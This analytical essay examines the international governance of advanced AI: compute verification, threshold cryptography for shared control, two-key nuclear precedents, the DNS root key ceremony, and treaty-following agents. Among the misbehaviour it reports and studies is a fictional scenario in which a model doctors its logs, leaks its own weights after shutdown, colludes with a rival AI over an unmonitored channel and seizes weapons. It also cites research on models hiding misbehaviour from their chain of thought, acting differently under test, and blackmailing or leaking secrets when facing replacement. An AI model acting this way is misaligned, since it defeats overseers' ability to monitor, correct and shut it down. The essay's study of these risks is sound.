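Plan A is therefore a mixture in which each company runs its own system, but two governments share control of how fast all the systems may improve. Plan A predicts that by 2035, about ten companies in three to six countries will have at least a quarter of the leading company's computing power. These companies would be less equal than the first premise suggests, since a company with a quarter of the chips can run only about a quarter as many copies of the same model.

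The plan counts chips because developers cannot do without them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives the same reason as its first argument for monitoring computing power. The equipment might add only 0.1–1% to the cost of a new data centre, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors.

The 98.5% is harder to assess. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. If China hid all of this, it would need a total stock equal to 44 million H100s for the hidden share to be only 1.5%. Inspectors would therefore probably have to find many of the smuggled chips, and the sellers' records might not lead to them. Some may be in data centres that are easy to spot, but Epoch's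 range is too wide for outsiders to promise that only 1.5% would stay hidden.

Plan A assumes that each side will cheat with whatever it can hide. It calculates that a secret project using 1.5% of the chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This is one reason it advises against going too slowly. Another is that arms agreements collapse. New START, the nuclear weapons treaty between Russia and the United States, broke down in 2023 and expired in 2026. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made cheating harder to detect. Under Plan A, companies would publish much of that research, and a hidden project's staff could read it too.

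Equal AI would not guarantee equal power, either. If the American and Chinese economies started at the same size, and the American economy grew by 150% a year while the Chinese economy grew by 100%, the American economy would be about nine times as large after ten years. The two governments would therefore also restrict AI-driven growth to zones that both could monitor.

Eventually, the chips would carry software that let either government halt them at any time. This would make cheating risky but would also let each government shut down much of the other's economy. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans still have paid jobs by 2036–37, so a halt would stop most of the country's work.

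### The politics of Plan A

The authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. A commenter in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum suspected the plan was too "out there" to persuade policymakers. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that it was still worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.

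China has a fairly clear reason to agree, because it is behind and the plan would enforce a tie, but the United States would be giving up its lead. In the interview by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo argues that this lead is dangerous to Americans themselves, since their own AI might turn on them or help a president end democracy. He compares the plan to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when their staffs worked together constantly while the Soviets spied on the American bomb project. However, that alliance had a common enemy, and leaders would first have to accept that runaway AI is one.

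A reader commenting on the plan's announcement objected that officials who believed superintelligence was close and dangerous would take over the AI companies, while officials who did not believe it would have no reason to make a deal with China. Officials could instead leave the companies in private hands and inspect them closely, as governments already do with nuclear power stations. But a takeover would merge each country's rival developers into one, and the third premise would then fail inside each country.

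Other critics called the chip rules a "global panopticon". Alexander replies that they resemble US rules for addictive medicines, under which manufacturers and pharmacies register and accept inspections while most people notice very little. Nobody would need a licence for a laptop, because training one frontier model would require linking 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers, which no government could do in secret. If production of such devices roughly doubled, governments might have to tax them or require chips that could not train AI.

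Alexander accepts that the plan would restrict freedom in one real way, by banning the training of new open-weight models after 2030. The duty to publish research is meant to make up for this, but he worries that a government might adopt the ban and drop the duty. A few licensed companies would then have closed models, and nobody could catch up with them. His comparison with medicines addresses the fear of being watched at home, but not this fear of concentrated power.

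### When the rivals make a deal

The third premise is hard to test because no rival superhuman systems exist yet. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores it in fiction. In its scenario, three American companies are within a month of one another at the start of 2027, and a Chinese company is more than six months behind.

In the autumn, two of the American companies merge to catch up with the leader, OpenBrain. The president then forces OpenBrain to sell most of its computing power to the merged company, so by November the three rivals have in effect become one.

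Two of the systems combine even earlier, at the start of October, without their owners' knowledge. OpenBrain's model, Agent-4, has goals its makers did not intend. It expects them to find out, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. The Chinese company tells its own model, Deep-1, to study the copy, but Deep-1 also has hidden goals, and the two start working together. Later that month, the US government has Agent-4 and a loyal American model, Elara-3, test each other. Agent-4 has doctored its logs, and the human experts find the results ambiguous.

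The president shuts Agent-4 down anyway, but it leaks its own weights, and more than a dozen governments that distrust the United States begin to use it. Agent-4 and Deep-1's successor gain control of weapons in several countries, then offer Elara-3 a settlement. They will leave Earth alone in return for three-quarters of the rest of the universe, and Elara-3 will keep the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies. The White House accepts. Other governments hear only about an arms-control treaty, and a new AI built by the three systems enforces both agreements.

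A story cannot show how likely any of this is. Its author chose the ending in which the deal holds, partly because that ending was easier to model, and Kokotajlo found the events a bit too fast and too optimistic. He adds that similar things often happen in his group's role-playing exercises, but those exercises reflect many of the same assumptions.

The story can show how the premises might work against each other. Agent-4 and Deep-1 cooperate because neither can seize power alone. Their near equality, which is supposed to protect people from any one system, also holds the alliance together.

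More rivals could still help, because more developers means a better chance that at least one builds a loyal system. Elara-3 eventually overtakes the others because it has America's chips. The author leaves open whether variety makes the world safer overall. Loyal systems have the advantage of truth and human support, but disloyal ones can break laws and attack wherever defence is weakest.

Countries A and B could make a secret alliance between their systems harder by having people, helped by simpler software, check every message the systems exchange. They could not just cut the connection, because B's system would need to warn A's about a new attack on software that both countries use. In the story, the systems negotiate their settlement over a channel that no human monitors.

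## Dividing the keys so that no party can act alone

A and B could also keep C's system without hiring joint staff, and give a digital key to each of several parties. Under a k-of-n threshold rule, an action needs the consent of at least k of the n keyholders. If A, B and C hold one key each and the rule is 2 of 3, B cannot turn the system against A's power grid unless C agrees. A joint institution could vote on each action under the same rule, but a country with troops in the data centre could ignore the vote. Cryptography can build the rule into the machine, so that an order has no effect without enough keys.

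### Two shares out of three

Ordinary locks are a very clumsy way to enforce a threshold rule. *How to Share a Secret* (1979), by the cryptographer Adi Shamir, begins with eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only if at least six of them are present. They would need 462 locks, one for each group of five that must be kept out, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir's method instead turns the secret into a number and gives each person one short share of it.

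For a 2-of-3 rule, the method uses a straight line whose value at x = 0 is the secret. Each holder gets one point on the line. Two points determine a line and one does not. The arithmetic is modulo 11, which means dividing every result by 11 and keeping only the remainder. If the secret is 5 and the line is 5 + 3x, the shares are:

| Holder | x | 5 + 3x | Share (modulo 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 8 | 8 |
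| B | 2 | 11 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 14 | 3 |

A and B can recover the secret from their two points. The line goes from 8 to 0 in one step, a change of −8, which is the same as 3 modulo 11. One step back from A's point gives 8 − 3 = 5. B and C find the same slope, and two steps back from B's point give 0 − 6 = −6, which is also 5 modulo 11. A and C also get 5.

A's share alone reveals nothing about the secret, because each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one line through A's point and the slope was chosen at random. If the secret were 0, the line would be 0 + 8x, and if it were 7, the line would be 7 + x. This depends on working modulo 11. In ordinary arithmetic, anyone who knew that the line sloped upwards could tell from A's share that the secret was below 8. Real systems use a prime number with dozens of digits, because a secret between 0 and 10 is easy to guess.

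Higher thresholds need curves, so a 4-of-7 rule uses a cubic, which four points determine. The holders can also replace their shares without changing the secret. If the new line is 5 + 7x, the secret is still 5, but the shares become 1, 8 and 4. A thief who stole A's old share and B's new one would have two 8s, and the flat line through them would give the wrong secret, 8. A thief therefore has to collect enough shares before the next replacement.

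### Signing without assembling the key

Someone has to put a divided secret back together to use it. Shamir imagined a company whose cheque-signing machine reads three executives' cards, briefly assembles the signature key, then destroys it. Anyone who had tampered with the machine could keep a copy of the key and sign later cheques without the executives.

A digital signature is a number that anyone can check with a public key but that only the holder of the matching private key can produce. Threshold signatures let several parties who each hold a share of the private key sign without bringing the shares together. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies a scheme in which holders use their shares on their own computers and send out only partial signatures.

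The shares above can show the principle. For A and B, the secret equals twice A's share minus B's, since 2 × 8 − 0 = 16, which is 5 modulo 11. Suppose the message to be signed produces the number 4. Someone who held the whole key would compute 4 × 5 and add a random number to hide the key. A and B can do this separately:

1. A picks the random number 6 and computes 6 + 4 × 2 × 8 = 70, which is 4 modulo 11.
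2. B picks 10 and computes 10 − 4 × 0 = 10.
3. A coordinator adds the two results and gets 14, which is 3.

A single signer with the key 5 and the random number 16 would have got 16 + 4 × 5 = 36, which is also 3. The group therefore produces the same signature without anyone computing the key. In the full protocol, the signers also publish commitments to their random numbers so that others can check the result, and each signer uses a second random number to prevent a known kind of forgery.

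The coordinator learns nothing secret and cannot sign alone, although it can delay a signature by failing to pass messages on. The holders can also send their results directly to each other, so the rule doesn't require a trusted coordinator. To create the key, they could have a dealer generate it and hand out the shares, but the dealer would see the whole key, and the others would have to trust the dealer to delete it. Alternatively, each holder can make up a random line and send every other holder one point on it. Each holder then adds up the points it received, and these sums are shares of a key that nobody has ever seen. A and B would want the second method, because C would be the obvious dealer.

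The protocol protects only against fewer than k dishonest holders, and a large enough quantum computer could break it. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invites cryptographers to submit better-documented schemes, including some that should resist quantum computers. NIST, the US standards agency, lists 24 preview talks for September and October 2026 on its page about the call.

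### How many keys to require

Suppose there are seven keyholders. Each has a 10% chance of joining any given attempt at misuse and a 20% chance of being absent when needed for a proper use, and they act independently. If one key is enough, the chance of misuse is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. If all seven are required, the chance that an absence blocks a proper use is 1 − 0.8⁷, or 79%.

| Keys required | Misuse succeeds | Proper use blocked |
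|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.27% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 15% |
| 7 | 0.00001% | 79% |

The best number of the seven keys to require depends on how much harm each failure would do. If misuse were 10 times as harmful as a blocked use, and attempts at both were equally common, requiring four keys would be best. If misuse were 100 times as harmful, five would be better. When an action requires k of n keys, any n − k + 1 holders can block it by refusing. Blocking takes four holders under a 4-of-7 rule, but only two under a 6-of-7 rule.

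The low figures depend on the holders being independent. Suppose four of the seven are close allies who always decide together, with a 10% chance of joining in misuse and a 20% chance of being absent as a group. They hold enough keys to act alone, so the chance of misuse under the 4-key rule rises from 0.27% to 10%. The chance of blocking rises to 20%, since the other three cannot act without them. Requiring a fifth key reduces the chance of misuse to 2.7%. Counting the allies as one party works better. If they share one key, the other three holders have one each, and any three of the four keys are enough to act, the chance of misuse falls to 0.37% and the chance of blocking to 18%.

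Seven signatures from one ministry give little more protection than one. The designers of a key system have to ask who pays, employs or could arrest each key holder, and they can't work that out from a formula.

### Two keys for a nuclear missile

Between 1959 and 1963, Britain and the United States used a 2-of-2 rule for nuclear weapons. The Royal Air Force operated 60 American Thor missiles, while American officers kept custody of the warheads. An agreement of February 1958 required both governments to agree to any launch. According to *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000), the British key started the launch sequence and the American key armed the warhead.

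The British government wanted this partly for show. The Labour opposition was attacking it over American nuclear weapons on British soil, and the government asked for a clause that "would at least appear" to give Britain some physical control.

In 1960 an RAF officer accidentally armed a missile by leaning on the American keyway. American engineers fixed the fault on all the missiles, but Britain later learned that a particular combination of accidents could once have launched many American missiles at the same time. One launch officer recalled that they all made a game of finding ways around the two keys, apparently to improve the system.

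The need for speed also weakened the American safeguard. Planners first meant to store the warheads away from the missiles, which meant a missile would take 24 to 57 hours to make ready. British intelligence then estimated that the government would get only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack. From May 1960 the warheads stayed on the missiles, which could then be ready in 15 minutes. An American official noted that US custody now amounted to holding one firing key, and that Britain could claim exclusive custody on the same grounds.

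The two keys protected Britain better than they protected the United States. British crews ran the sites, and Twigge and Scott think the crews could perhaps have armed the missiles on their own in a crisis. The Americans could hardly have launched without the British, because only one American serviceman took part in the procedure.

The United States addressed this weakness in other weapons by building locks into them. President Kennedy ordered these locks, called permissive action links, for all nuclear weapons sent to NATO commands, whether for American or allied forces (White House, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, 1962). The Thors never received them. A weapons designer quoted by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2004) compared the difficulty of bypassing a link to that of removing a patient's tonsils from the wrong end. The links also guard against terrorists and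 rogue American troops, but Bellovin says they were originally meant to guard against allies.

The earliest permissive action links were little more than locks on the firing controls. Later ones encrypted the data a weapon needs to detonate properly, and some wrecked the weapon if anyone tampered with it. An ally could then keep the weapon in its own bunker without being able to use it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that no single device could improve both safety and readiness, which is the same trade-off as in the table of seven holders. The links also leave the codes with one government, so Washington could veto its allies' use of American weapons without giving them a say in its own.

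### The key to the internet's root

The internet's domain-name system translates names into computers' numeric addresses. A computer can check that an address is genuine through a chain of digital signatures, which starts from a single key for the top of the system, called the root. Someone with a copy of that key could help pass off forged addresses as real ones. In June 2010, 14 volunteers took part in the first ceremony to use the key, according to CircleID's *First DNSSEC Key Ceremony for the Root Zone Held Today* (2010).

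An affiliate of ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates domain names, operates the key and keeps it in sealed devices at two sites in the United States. The devices never connect to a network and can destroy the key if they detect tampering, according to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025). Each site has seven outside experts, called crypto officers, and activating a device requires three of them. None may be affiliated with ICANN, the operator or Verisign, the company that maintains the root's records. Both rules come from the *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) of IANA, the body responsible for the internet's names and numbers.

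IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) describes how a signing works:

1. Two members of staff open two safes, one with the devices in it and the other with the officers' deposit boxes. Nobody may know both combinations.
2. An officer and the ceremony's administrator each turn a key to open the officer's box, which holds the officer's credentials in a tamper-evident bag.
3. The officers use their credentials to activate a device.
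4. The participants check the file they are about to sign. A known representative of the company that sent it may read out the file's digital fingerprint, for example, or the software may check it against the previous request.
5. The device signs what the root needs for the next quarter, and staff lock everything away again.

Ceremonies usually take place four times a year. The operator has to schedule each one for at least 33 days before the quarter it covers, which leaves about a month to try again if too few officers turn up. One officer's account, LACNIC's *DNS Root Key Signing*, names four officers at the April 2025 ceremony, and having one more than the rule requires is a simple way to reduce the risk of blocking.

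The 14 current officers come from 13 countries, including Chile, Sri Lanka, Tanzania and the United States, according to IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*. They serve as individuals from the technical community, not as delegates of their governments. The public can look up their names and judge how independent they are, but anyone who wanted to threaten them could look up the names too.

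Each device contains the whole signing key, and the officers hold credentials that unlock it, not pieces of the key. Secret sharing protects the backups, with seven other volunteers each keeping one share of a recovery key in a bank deposit box or somewhere similar. *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, a design from a 2008 US government consultation, would have divided the signing key itself among several operators. In the current system, one organisation still owns the machines, employs the staff and writes the script. The officers make secret misuse much harder, but they could not physically stop that organisation from shutting them out.

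### What a key can guard in an AI system

A key can guard an AI system only at a point where a machine checks for it. This covers some of the five powers better than others:

| Power | What the keyholders could guard | What they could not |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | A new mandate takes effect only with k signatures | How the system interprets the mandate |
| Giving orders | A few grave orders, such as shutting down a network, need k signatures | Thousands of routine orders |
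| Altering the system | The machines load only weights and code that k holders have signed | Faults that were there before they signed |
| Stopping the system | The chips run only while k holders keep renewing a licence | The host cutting off the electricity |
| Holding the machines | Nothing directly | Physical possession |

A threshold rule works best for changes to the mandate. These should be rare, the text is short enough for people to read, and a delay of a few days seldom does much harm. The rule works worst for repairs. Anthropic's first partners found an average of over 160 serious flaws a day, and no group could hold a ceremony for each one.

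In Forethought's plan, the nine founding governments would need six of their shares to decrypt the model's weights. If each government again has a 10% chance of misusing the model, and they act independently, the chance that six would join in misusing it is about 0.006%. But the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence in the Five Eyes alliance. If those five acted as one, they would need only one more government, and the chance would be about 3.4%. That is still a much lower risk than if any one government could decrypt the weights alone.

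Dividing the weights protects a model in storage, but ordinary chips need the weights in readable form to run it. The machines therefore have the same weakness as Shamir's cheque-signing device, and it lasts much longer. NIST's call also covers fully homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data while it stays encrypted. This could remove the weakness in principle, but it needs too much extra computation to be practical yet for the largest models.

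Secure hardware is a cheaper compromise. Some processors have sealed areas, called enclaves, that decrypt data internally and issue a signed statement of which program they are running. Keyholders could release their shares only to an enclave that proved it was running the agreed program. But in October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves with equipment costing under $1,000. Their attack, called TEE.fail, requires physical access to the server, which the host of an AI system always has.

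Multi-party approval already exists inside companies. In May 2025, Anthropic began to require two people to authorise access to model weights. This helps against one dishonest employee, but less against a director who can give orders to both approvers. The two inspectors in Scher and colleagues' US-China draft would be harder to pressure because they answer to different governments.

Keys can also control computing power. The halt software in Plan A amounts to a 2-of-2 rule, since the chips run only while both governments consent.

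### Copies, hosts and hidden loyalties

These protections cover only the copies the keyholders know about. A thief with readable weights and enough chips needs nobody's signature, and replacing the shares afterwards does not help. C is a particular problem because it trained the system and had the whole model before anyone divided it. It could give A and B their shares and keep a complete copy, and there is still no way to prove that it has not.

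The host poses a similar danger. If A's data centres run the system, A cannot forge B's signature, but its engineers might replace the program that checks for signatures with one that does not. A permissive action link resists this because the lock is built deep inside the weapon. An equivalent for AI would have to be built into the chips, and thousands of chips would need it. C's system also cannot be kept in a safe most of the time, as the root's devices are, because it has to run day and night. If it ran in several countries, no single host could take over every copy, but one copy would be enough for an attack.

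A threshold signature also cannot detect a secret loyalty that someone trained into the model earlier. It proves only that the weights are the ones the holders approved. The threshold can even protect such a loyalty. Suppose auditors find that C's system secretly serves A's president, and removing the loyalty takes five of seven keys. Three key holders friendly to A could block the repair by refusing to sign. Auditors therefore need to examine the model before the holders first sign it. The holders could also agree in advance to a lower threshold for restoring an earlier, approved version.

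### Signing what nobody understands

The signature scheme works equally well for a sensible order and a disastrous one. Connolly and colleagues warn about this in their specification and recommend that signers check each message before signing it. For a payment, they can check the amount and recipient, and at the root ceremony, they can compare a fingerprint. But an update to C's system might change billions of weights, and comparing fingerprints would show only that everyone had received the same file.

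The keyholders would probably ask an AI to explain the update. If all seven asked the same model and did what it advised, their decisions would no longer be independent. If that model wrongly recommended a dangerous change 10% of the time, the chance of misuse would be 10% whether the rule required one key or seven.

They could use advisers from different developers, and B's keyholder could have B's own engineers try the update on a test copy of a waterworks before signing. This would take days and cost money, and the engineers might still miss a fault that appeared only in a war. A change to the mandate can usually wait that long, but during an attack on B's banks, B's keyholder would have to choose between signing without a proper check and leaving the banks undefended.

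## An agent that obeys its owner except where an agreed text forbids it

Keyholders cannot check every order in time. A and B could avoid most of that checking by agreeing on a treaty that lists what nobody may order and building the list into the agents. Each state would own and command its own copy of C's system. A's copy would carry out A's orders unless they breached the treaty, and nobody in B would have to sign those orders.

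This is bounded obedience. The owner still chooses the goals and gives the orders, and the text only rules some of them out.

| What A's minister does | Full obedience | Bounded obedience | Delegated authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders a useful repair | The agent makes it | The agent makes it | The agent makes it if it judges the repair worthwhile |
| Orders a costly, pointless repair | The agent makes it | The agent makes it | The agent may decline |
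| Orders a blackout in B | The agent attacks | The agent refuses, because the treaty forbids it | The agent decides under its mandate |
| Orders nothing | The agent waits | The agent waits | The agent may act anyway |

A bounded agent follows foolish orders if the text allows them, so it protects people only from the harms that the text's drafters thought to forbid.

### From lawful agents to treaties

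In *Law-Following AI 3*, Cullen O'Keefe illustrates the underlying problem with two companies, X and Y, that lead the race to AGI. They consider a deal to adopt minimum safety measures and split the profits. X worries that Y will build an agent whose only goal is to raise the value of Y's shares. The agent could create a helper program that secretly earns money and posts cheques straight to Y's shareholders. The money would never pass through Y, so X would struggle to claim its half even if it found out. The agent might also corrupt the courts. X therefore turns down a deal that would have benefited both companies.

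O'Keefe's remedy was a contract with these main terms:

- Every sufficiently advanced agent that either company uses must obey the law, and must have instructions to treat itself as bound by the contract.
- A neutral third party, sworn to confidentiality, may inspect the agents and how the companies develop them.
- In a dispute, neither company may use AI to its advantage unless the other has equal access to it.
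- Where the contract is ambiguous, the reading that restricts the agents more applies.

He expected such a contract to be much better than one between companies with lawless agents, though not watertight. He and others later developed the idea into a general proposal for law-following AI agents, which are loyal to their principals but refuse to break the law for them.

A reader of the post objected that the law can be wicked, since an AI that obeyed it in the 1940s would have handed Jews over to the Nazis. O'Keefe agreed that this problem needed more work, and that nobody was close to settling whose law an agent should follow when it acts across borders.

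A treaty avoids part of the second difficulty because both states have agreed to it. A's own law would give B little protection, since A's legislature could legalize an attack on B at any time. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, applies O'Keefe's idea to states. In its design, only the states have legal duties under the treaty. For the agents, the text is a technical limit on which goals they may accept and how they may pursue them, so the design does not rely on an AI respecting the law or fearing punishment.

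### Why a loyal agent can make its own state less believable

*Treaty-Following AI* argues that A's officials have reason to limit even an agent that already does what they want, because agents that are loyal but lawless, which it calls "henchmen", weaken the promises of the state they serve. A henchman breaks a treaty whenever it judges that doing so would help its owner, even if nobody has ordered it to.

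Suppose A's agent plants a back door in B's power grid because A might want one some day. A's president doesn't know about it and would have forbidden it. B's engineers find the back door but cannot tell whether anyone ordered it, so B's government assumes that A's government did. The next time A's president promises to leave the grid alone, B has little reason to believe the promise. The commitment problem was that A could not bind its future governments, and henchmen make it worse because A also cannot vouch for what its agents are doing now.

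States have always had some trouble keeping soldiers and spies within the law. But people refuse some orders out of conscience and may leak what they have seen, and they have to worry about foreign sanctions, prosecution, and what a later government at home might do to their careers. An AI agent has little reason to worry about such penalties, and it may be better at hiding what it has done.

Experiments on cheating support part of this argument. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, reported 13 experiments, most of them built around a simple game. Participants saw ten die rolls in private and earned one US cent for each point they reported, so reporting a six always paid best. Two studies, with 597 and 801 participants, compared ways of handing the reporting to a machine, and their results were nearly identical:

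| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| They told the machine what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| They chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, and 975 others acted as agents with a financial incentive to follow them. When the instructions asked for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79%. A fourth study let participants hide income from a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, human agents complied with roughly 25–40% of requests for full cheating, while the models complied with about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die game.

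The result with the dial may matter most for treaties. A minister who would never write "black out B's grid" might set the goal "make sure B cannot threaten us by spring" and let the agent decide how. An agent that checked only its orders would find nothing wrong with that goal, so it has to check its own plans too.

Köbis and colleagues also tried six ways of discouraging the models from cheating. A flat ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the participant's own instructions, worked best. It beat a general reminder about fairness and integrity, though it usually did not stop all cheating. This favours treaties that list specific forbidden acts. But A's officials write the instructions and could leave the ban out, so engineers would have to build it in somewhere the officials could not reach. The stakes were a few cents, and all four models are old by the standards of 2026.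 Nobody had trained them to follow a treaty, so the experiments cannot show how well such training would work.

### One order, step by step

*Treaty-Following AI* suggests building the check for treaty breaches into a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before it acts. Suppose the treaty between states A and B forbids each state's agents to "interrupt an essential service" in the other's territory, and requires them to refuse any act with more than a 5% chance of being a breach. Criminals then attack A's banks through a server at a waterworks in B, and A's minister orders its agent to shut the server down.

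1. The agent looks for treaty problems in the goal and in its plan. Protecting A's banks is lawful, but the plan reaches into B.
2. It finds the relevant article and works through the possible readings. "Interrupt" could cover any outage, or only one that leaves customers without water.
3. The text does not settle this, so the agent consults other rules of international law and the rulings of the treaty's tribunal. The tribunal once counted a ten-minute outage at a hospital that harmed no patients. The agent gives the stricter reading a 70% chance of being right.
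4. It estimates the risk. Under the stricter reading, the shutdown is certainly a breach. Under the looser one, it is a breach only if customers lose water, which the agent thinks 20% likely. The total is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 76%.
5. Since 76% is far above the limit, the agent refuses. It proposes blocking the server's traffic where it enters A and asking B's engineers to disconnect the machine.

An order to black out B's whole grid would need much less analysis, because it breaches the article on any reading. Most repairs inside A would need almost none. A full legal study of every act would take too much computing, so the paper suggests shortcuts, such as stored reasoning from similar cases or specialist agents that give legal advice. People similarly consult a lawyer only when something looks doubtful.

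A limit on the risk of each act does not limit the total risk. If the agent performs 100 acts, each with an independent 4% chance of being a breach, there is a 98% chance that at least one will be a breach. A's minister could also divide a forbidden job into harmless parts. He might ask for a map of the waterworks' pumps on Monday and a list of its software flaws on Tuesday, then give both to a human hacker. The agent would have to examine series of orders as well as single ones, and the treaty would need a limit on the combined risk.

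Bounded obedience also works better for bans than for duties. The article suggests that treaty-following agents could make state A's promise to share AI profits with state B nearly irrevocable. But if A's officials never order the payments, an agent that waits for orders has nothing to refuse. To keep the promise, the agent would need standing power to pay B without A's permission, which is a step towards delegated authority.

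### What inspectors would still have to see

Under an ordinary treaty, B's inspectors would have to watch how A uses its system, which would expose the secrets that states refuse inspection to protect. With treaty-following agents, inspectors could examine how A built the agent and which text it follows, without examining most of A's daily orders. O'Keefe's neutral third party would reduce the exposure further, because nobody from B would enter A's data centres.

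Inspectors would not need to make either side certain. In the earlier example, A considers going to war before B takes command of C's system. War is worth 5 to A. Peace is worth 5.5 if the balance of power stays as it is, but only 1 if B can black out A's grid. Suppose A believes that B's agent would refuse an order to black out the grid with probability q, and that a refusal would leave the balance unchanged. Peace is then worth 5.5q + (1 − q) to A, which is at least 5 only if A is about 89% sure or more that the agent would refuse.

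Reaching 90% would be hard. The two states could publish the treaty text and their agents' standing instructions, as some AI companies do with theirs. *Treaty-Following AI* points out that they would still have to verify that the deployed agents were using those instructions and kept using them. A digital fingerprint could show that B had loaded the approved weights, but B owns the machines and could forge that proof with an attack like TEE.fail. Inspectors would also have to return after every update, and C's system would need frequent updates because attackers keep changing their methods.

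The agents would reduce the conflict between transparency and security but not end it, because the neutral inspector would also learn a great deal. To test whether A's agent refuses to attack B's waterworks, someone has to order a working copy to attack them and watch what it does. An inspector with such a copy would be a natural target for spies from both states.

### Whether models can apply the law to themselves

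The best scores for AI in international law come from the Jessup moot court, a competition in which students argue an invented dispute between states. For *GenAI as an International Lawyer*, Charlotin and Ridi (2025) had Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o produce ten complete written pleadings with minimal human help. With the organisers' agreement, they entered the pleadings anonymously in the 2025 competition, and the judges did not know that AI had written them. The pleadings consistently earned average to superior scores, some of them nearly perfect, but the judges' comments revealed factual errors, invented citations and superficial legal analysis.

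Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes. However, a treaty-following agent has to judge whether its own actions comply with the treaty, which is a different task from arguing one side's case in a memorial. An agent that was very good at advocacy might be better at finding a respectable argument for whatever its owner wanted.

Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis tested a task closer to judging in *Large Language Models and International Law*. They questioned ChatGPT and Meta AI about customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. Both models identified the main rules and distinguished settled ones from disputed ones, but the evidence they gave was much worse. ChatGPT listed Australia among the states that had objected to Peru's claim to a territorial sea of 200 nautical miles, but its sources only confirmed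 Australia's own limit of 12. For the positions of a group of African, Asian and Latin American states on another rule, it cited only one report, on the rights of gay and transgender people in Africa, which contained no evidence of those positions.

Deeks and Hollis then asked ChatGPT what method it had used, and it gave the textbook answer: look at what states do and whether they believe the law requires it. When they asked for a more technical explanation in a separate chat, ChatGPT replied that it predicts likely words and does not evaluate evidence of what states do. They conclude that the model imitates a legal analysis without carrying it out. The second answer is no better evidence than the first, since the model generated both in the same way, but the bad citations support their conclusion. They do not claim that their two exploratory case studies are definitive.

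A treaty should be easier for a model to apply than customary law, because the model can have the whole text in its context while it reasons. But when the text is unclear, the third step of the check requires the agent to consult the same scattered sources.

More broadly, an agent's stated reasoning may not be what caused its decision. *Treaty-Following AI* cites experiments in which researchers biased a model's answer with a hint and the model gave a different, plausible reason for it. In others, developers penalised a model for writing down plans to misbehave, and it learned to leave them out of its chain of thought while still misbehaving. Legal reasoning may be especially prone to this because a slanted premise can make the answer easier to reach. In some other complex problems, a false step spoils the result, so the model has to write roughly honest steps to succeed.

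One reply is that nobody can read a human judge's mind either. People trust judges who rule consistently and resist bribes and pressure. A and B could likewise give the agents thousands of test orders until both accepted the pattern of refusals. This standard is reasonable for ordinary cases but weaker for the few orders that matter most, because some models behave differently when they recognise a test, and nobody can simulate a war convincingly. The article also reports tests in which leading models resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when they faced replacement, often despite direct commands not to. An agent can understand a rule and still break it, as the incidents of 2026 confirmed. According to the article, today's agents are too brittle and unreliable for direct use under such a treaty.

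### Vague words and friendly readings

Drafters can't foresee every case a treaty will have to cover. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests making treaties much longer than usual, since an agent can search thousands of pages in moments. A treaty could then have separate rules for individual military bases, undersea cables or data centres. It should also state its purpose clearly, so that the agent can choose the reading that serves that purpose, and it could set up a tribunal for disputes. But a longer treaty can contain more contradictions, and diplomats may fail to agree on it.

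O'Keefe's rule that the stricter reading applies would have settled the waterworks case without anyone having to estimate probabilities. But the rule would make A and B slower to defend themselves. An attacker who had read the treaty would also know to work from servers in waterworks and hospitals, where the other state's agent could not act against them.

Even a clear text may leave two defensible readings, one better for A and one better for B. Government lawyers routinely prefer the reading that suits their government, and A is unlikely to buy an agent that never favours A's reading. Models also tend to give users the answers they want, which makes A's agent more likely to favour A. According to the article, states could tolerate small differences as long as both agents kept to the core of the treaty. In the network-defence case, though, the agents could disagree about what counts as an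 attack, and even a small difference there might leave a city without power.

Someone could also corrupt the sources that the agent consults. The Pravda network, a group of websites and social media accounts, has published as many as 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence what AI models learn. Later tests found that leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least a third of the time. A state could similarly flood the internet with false accounts of how governments had applied a treaty. The two parties can largely prevent this by having their agents accept only records that both parties have authenticated.

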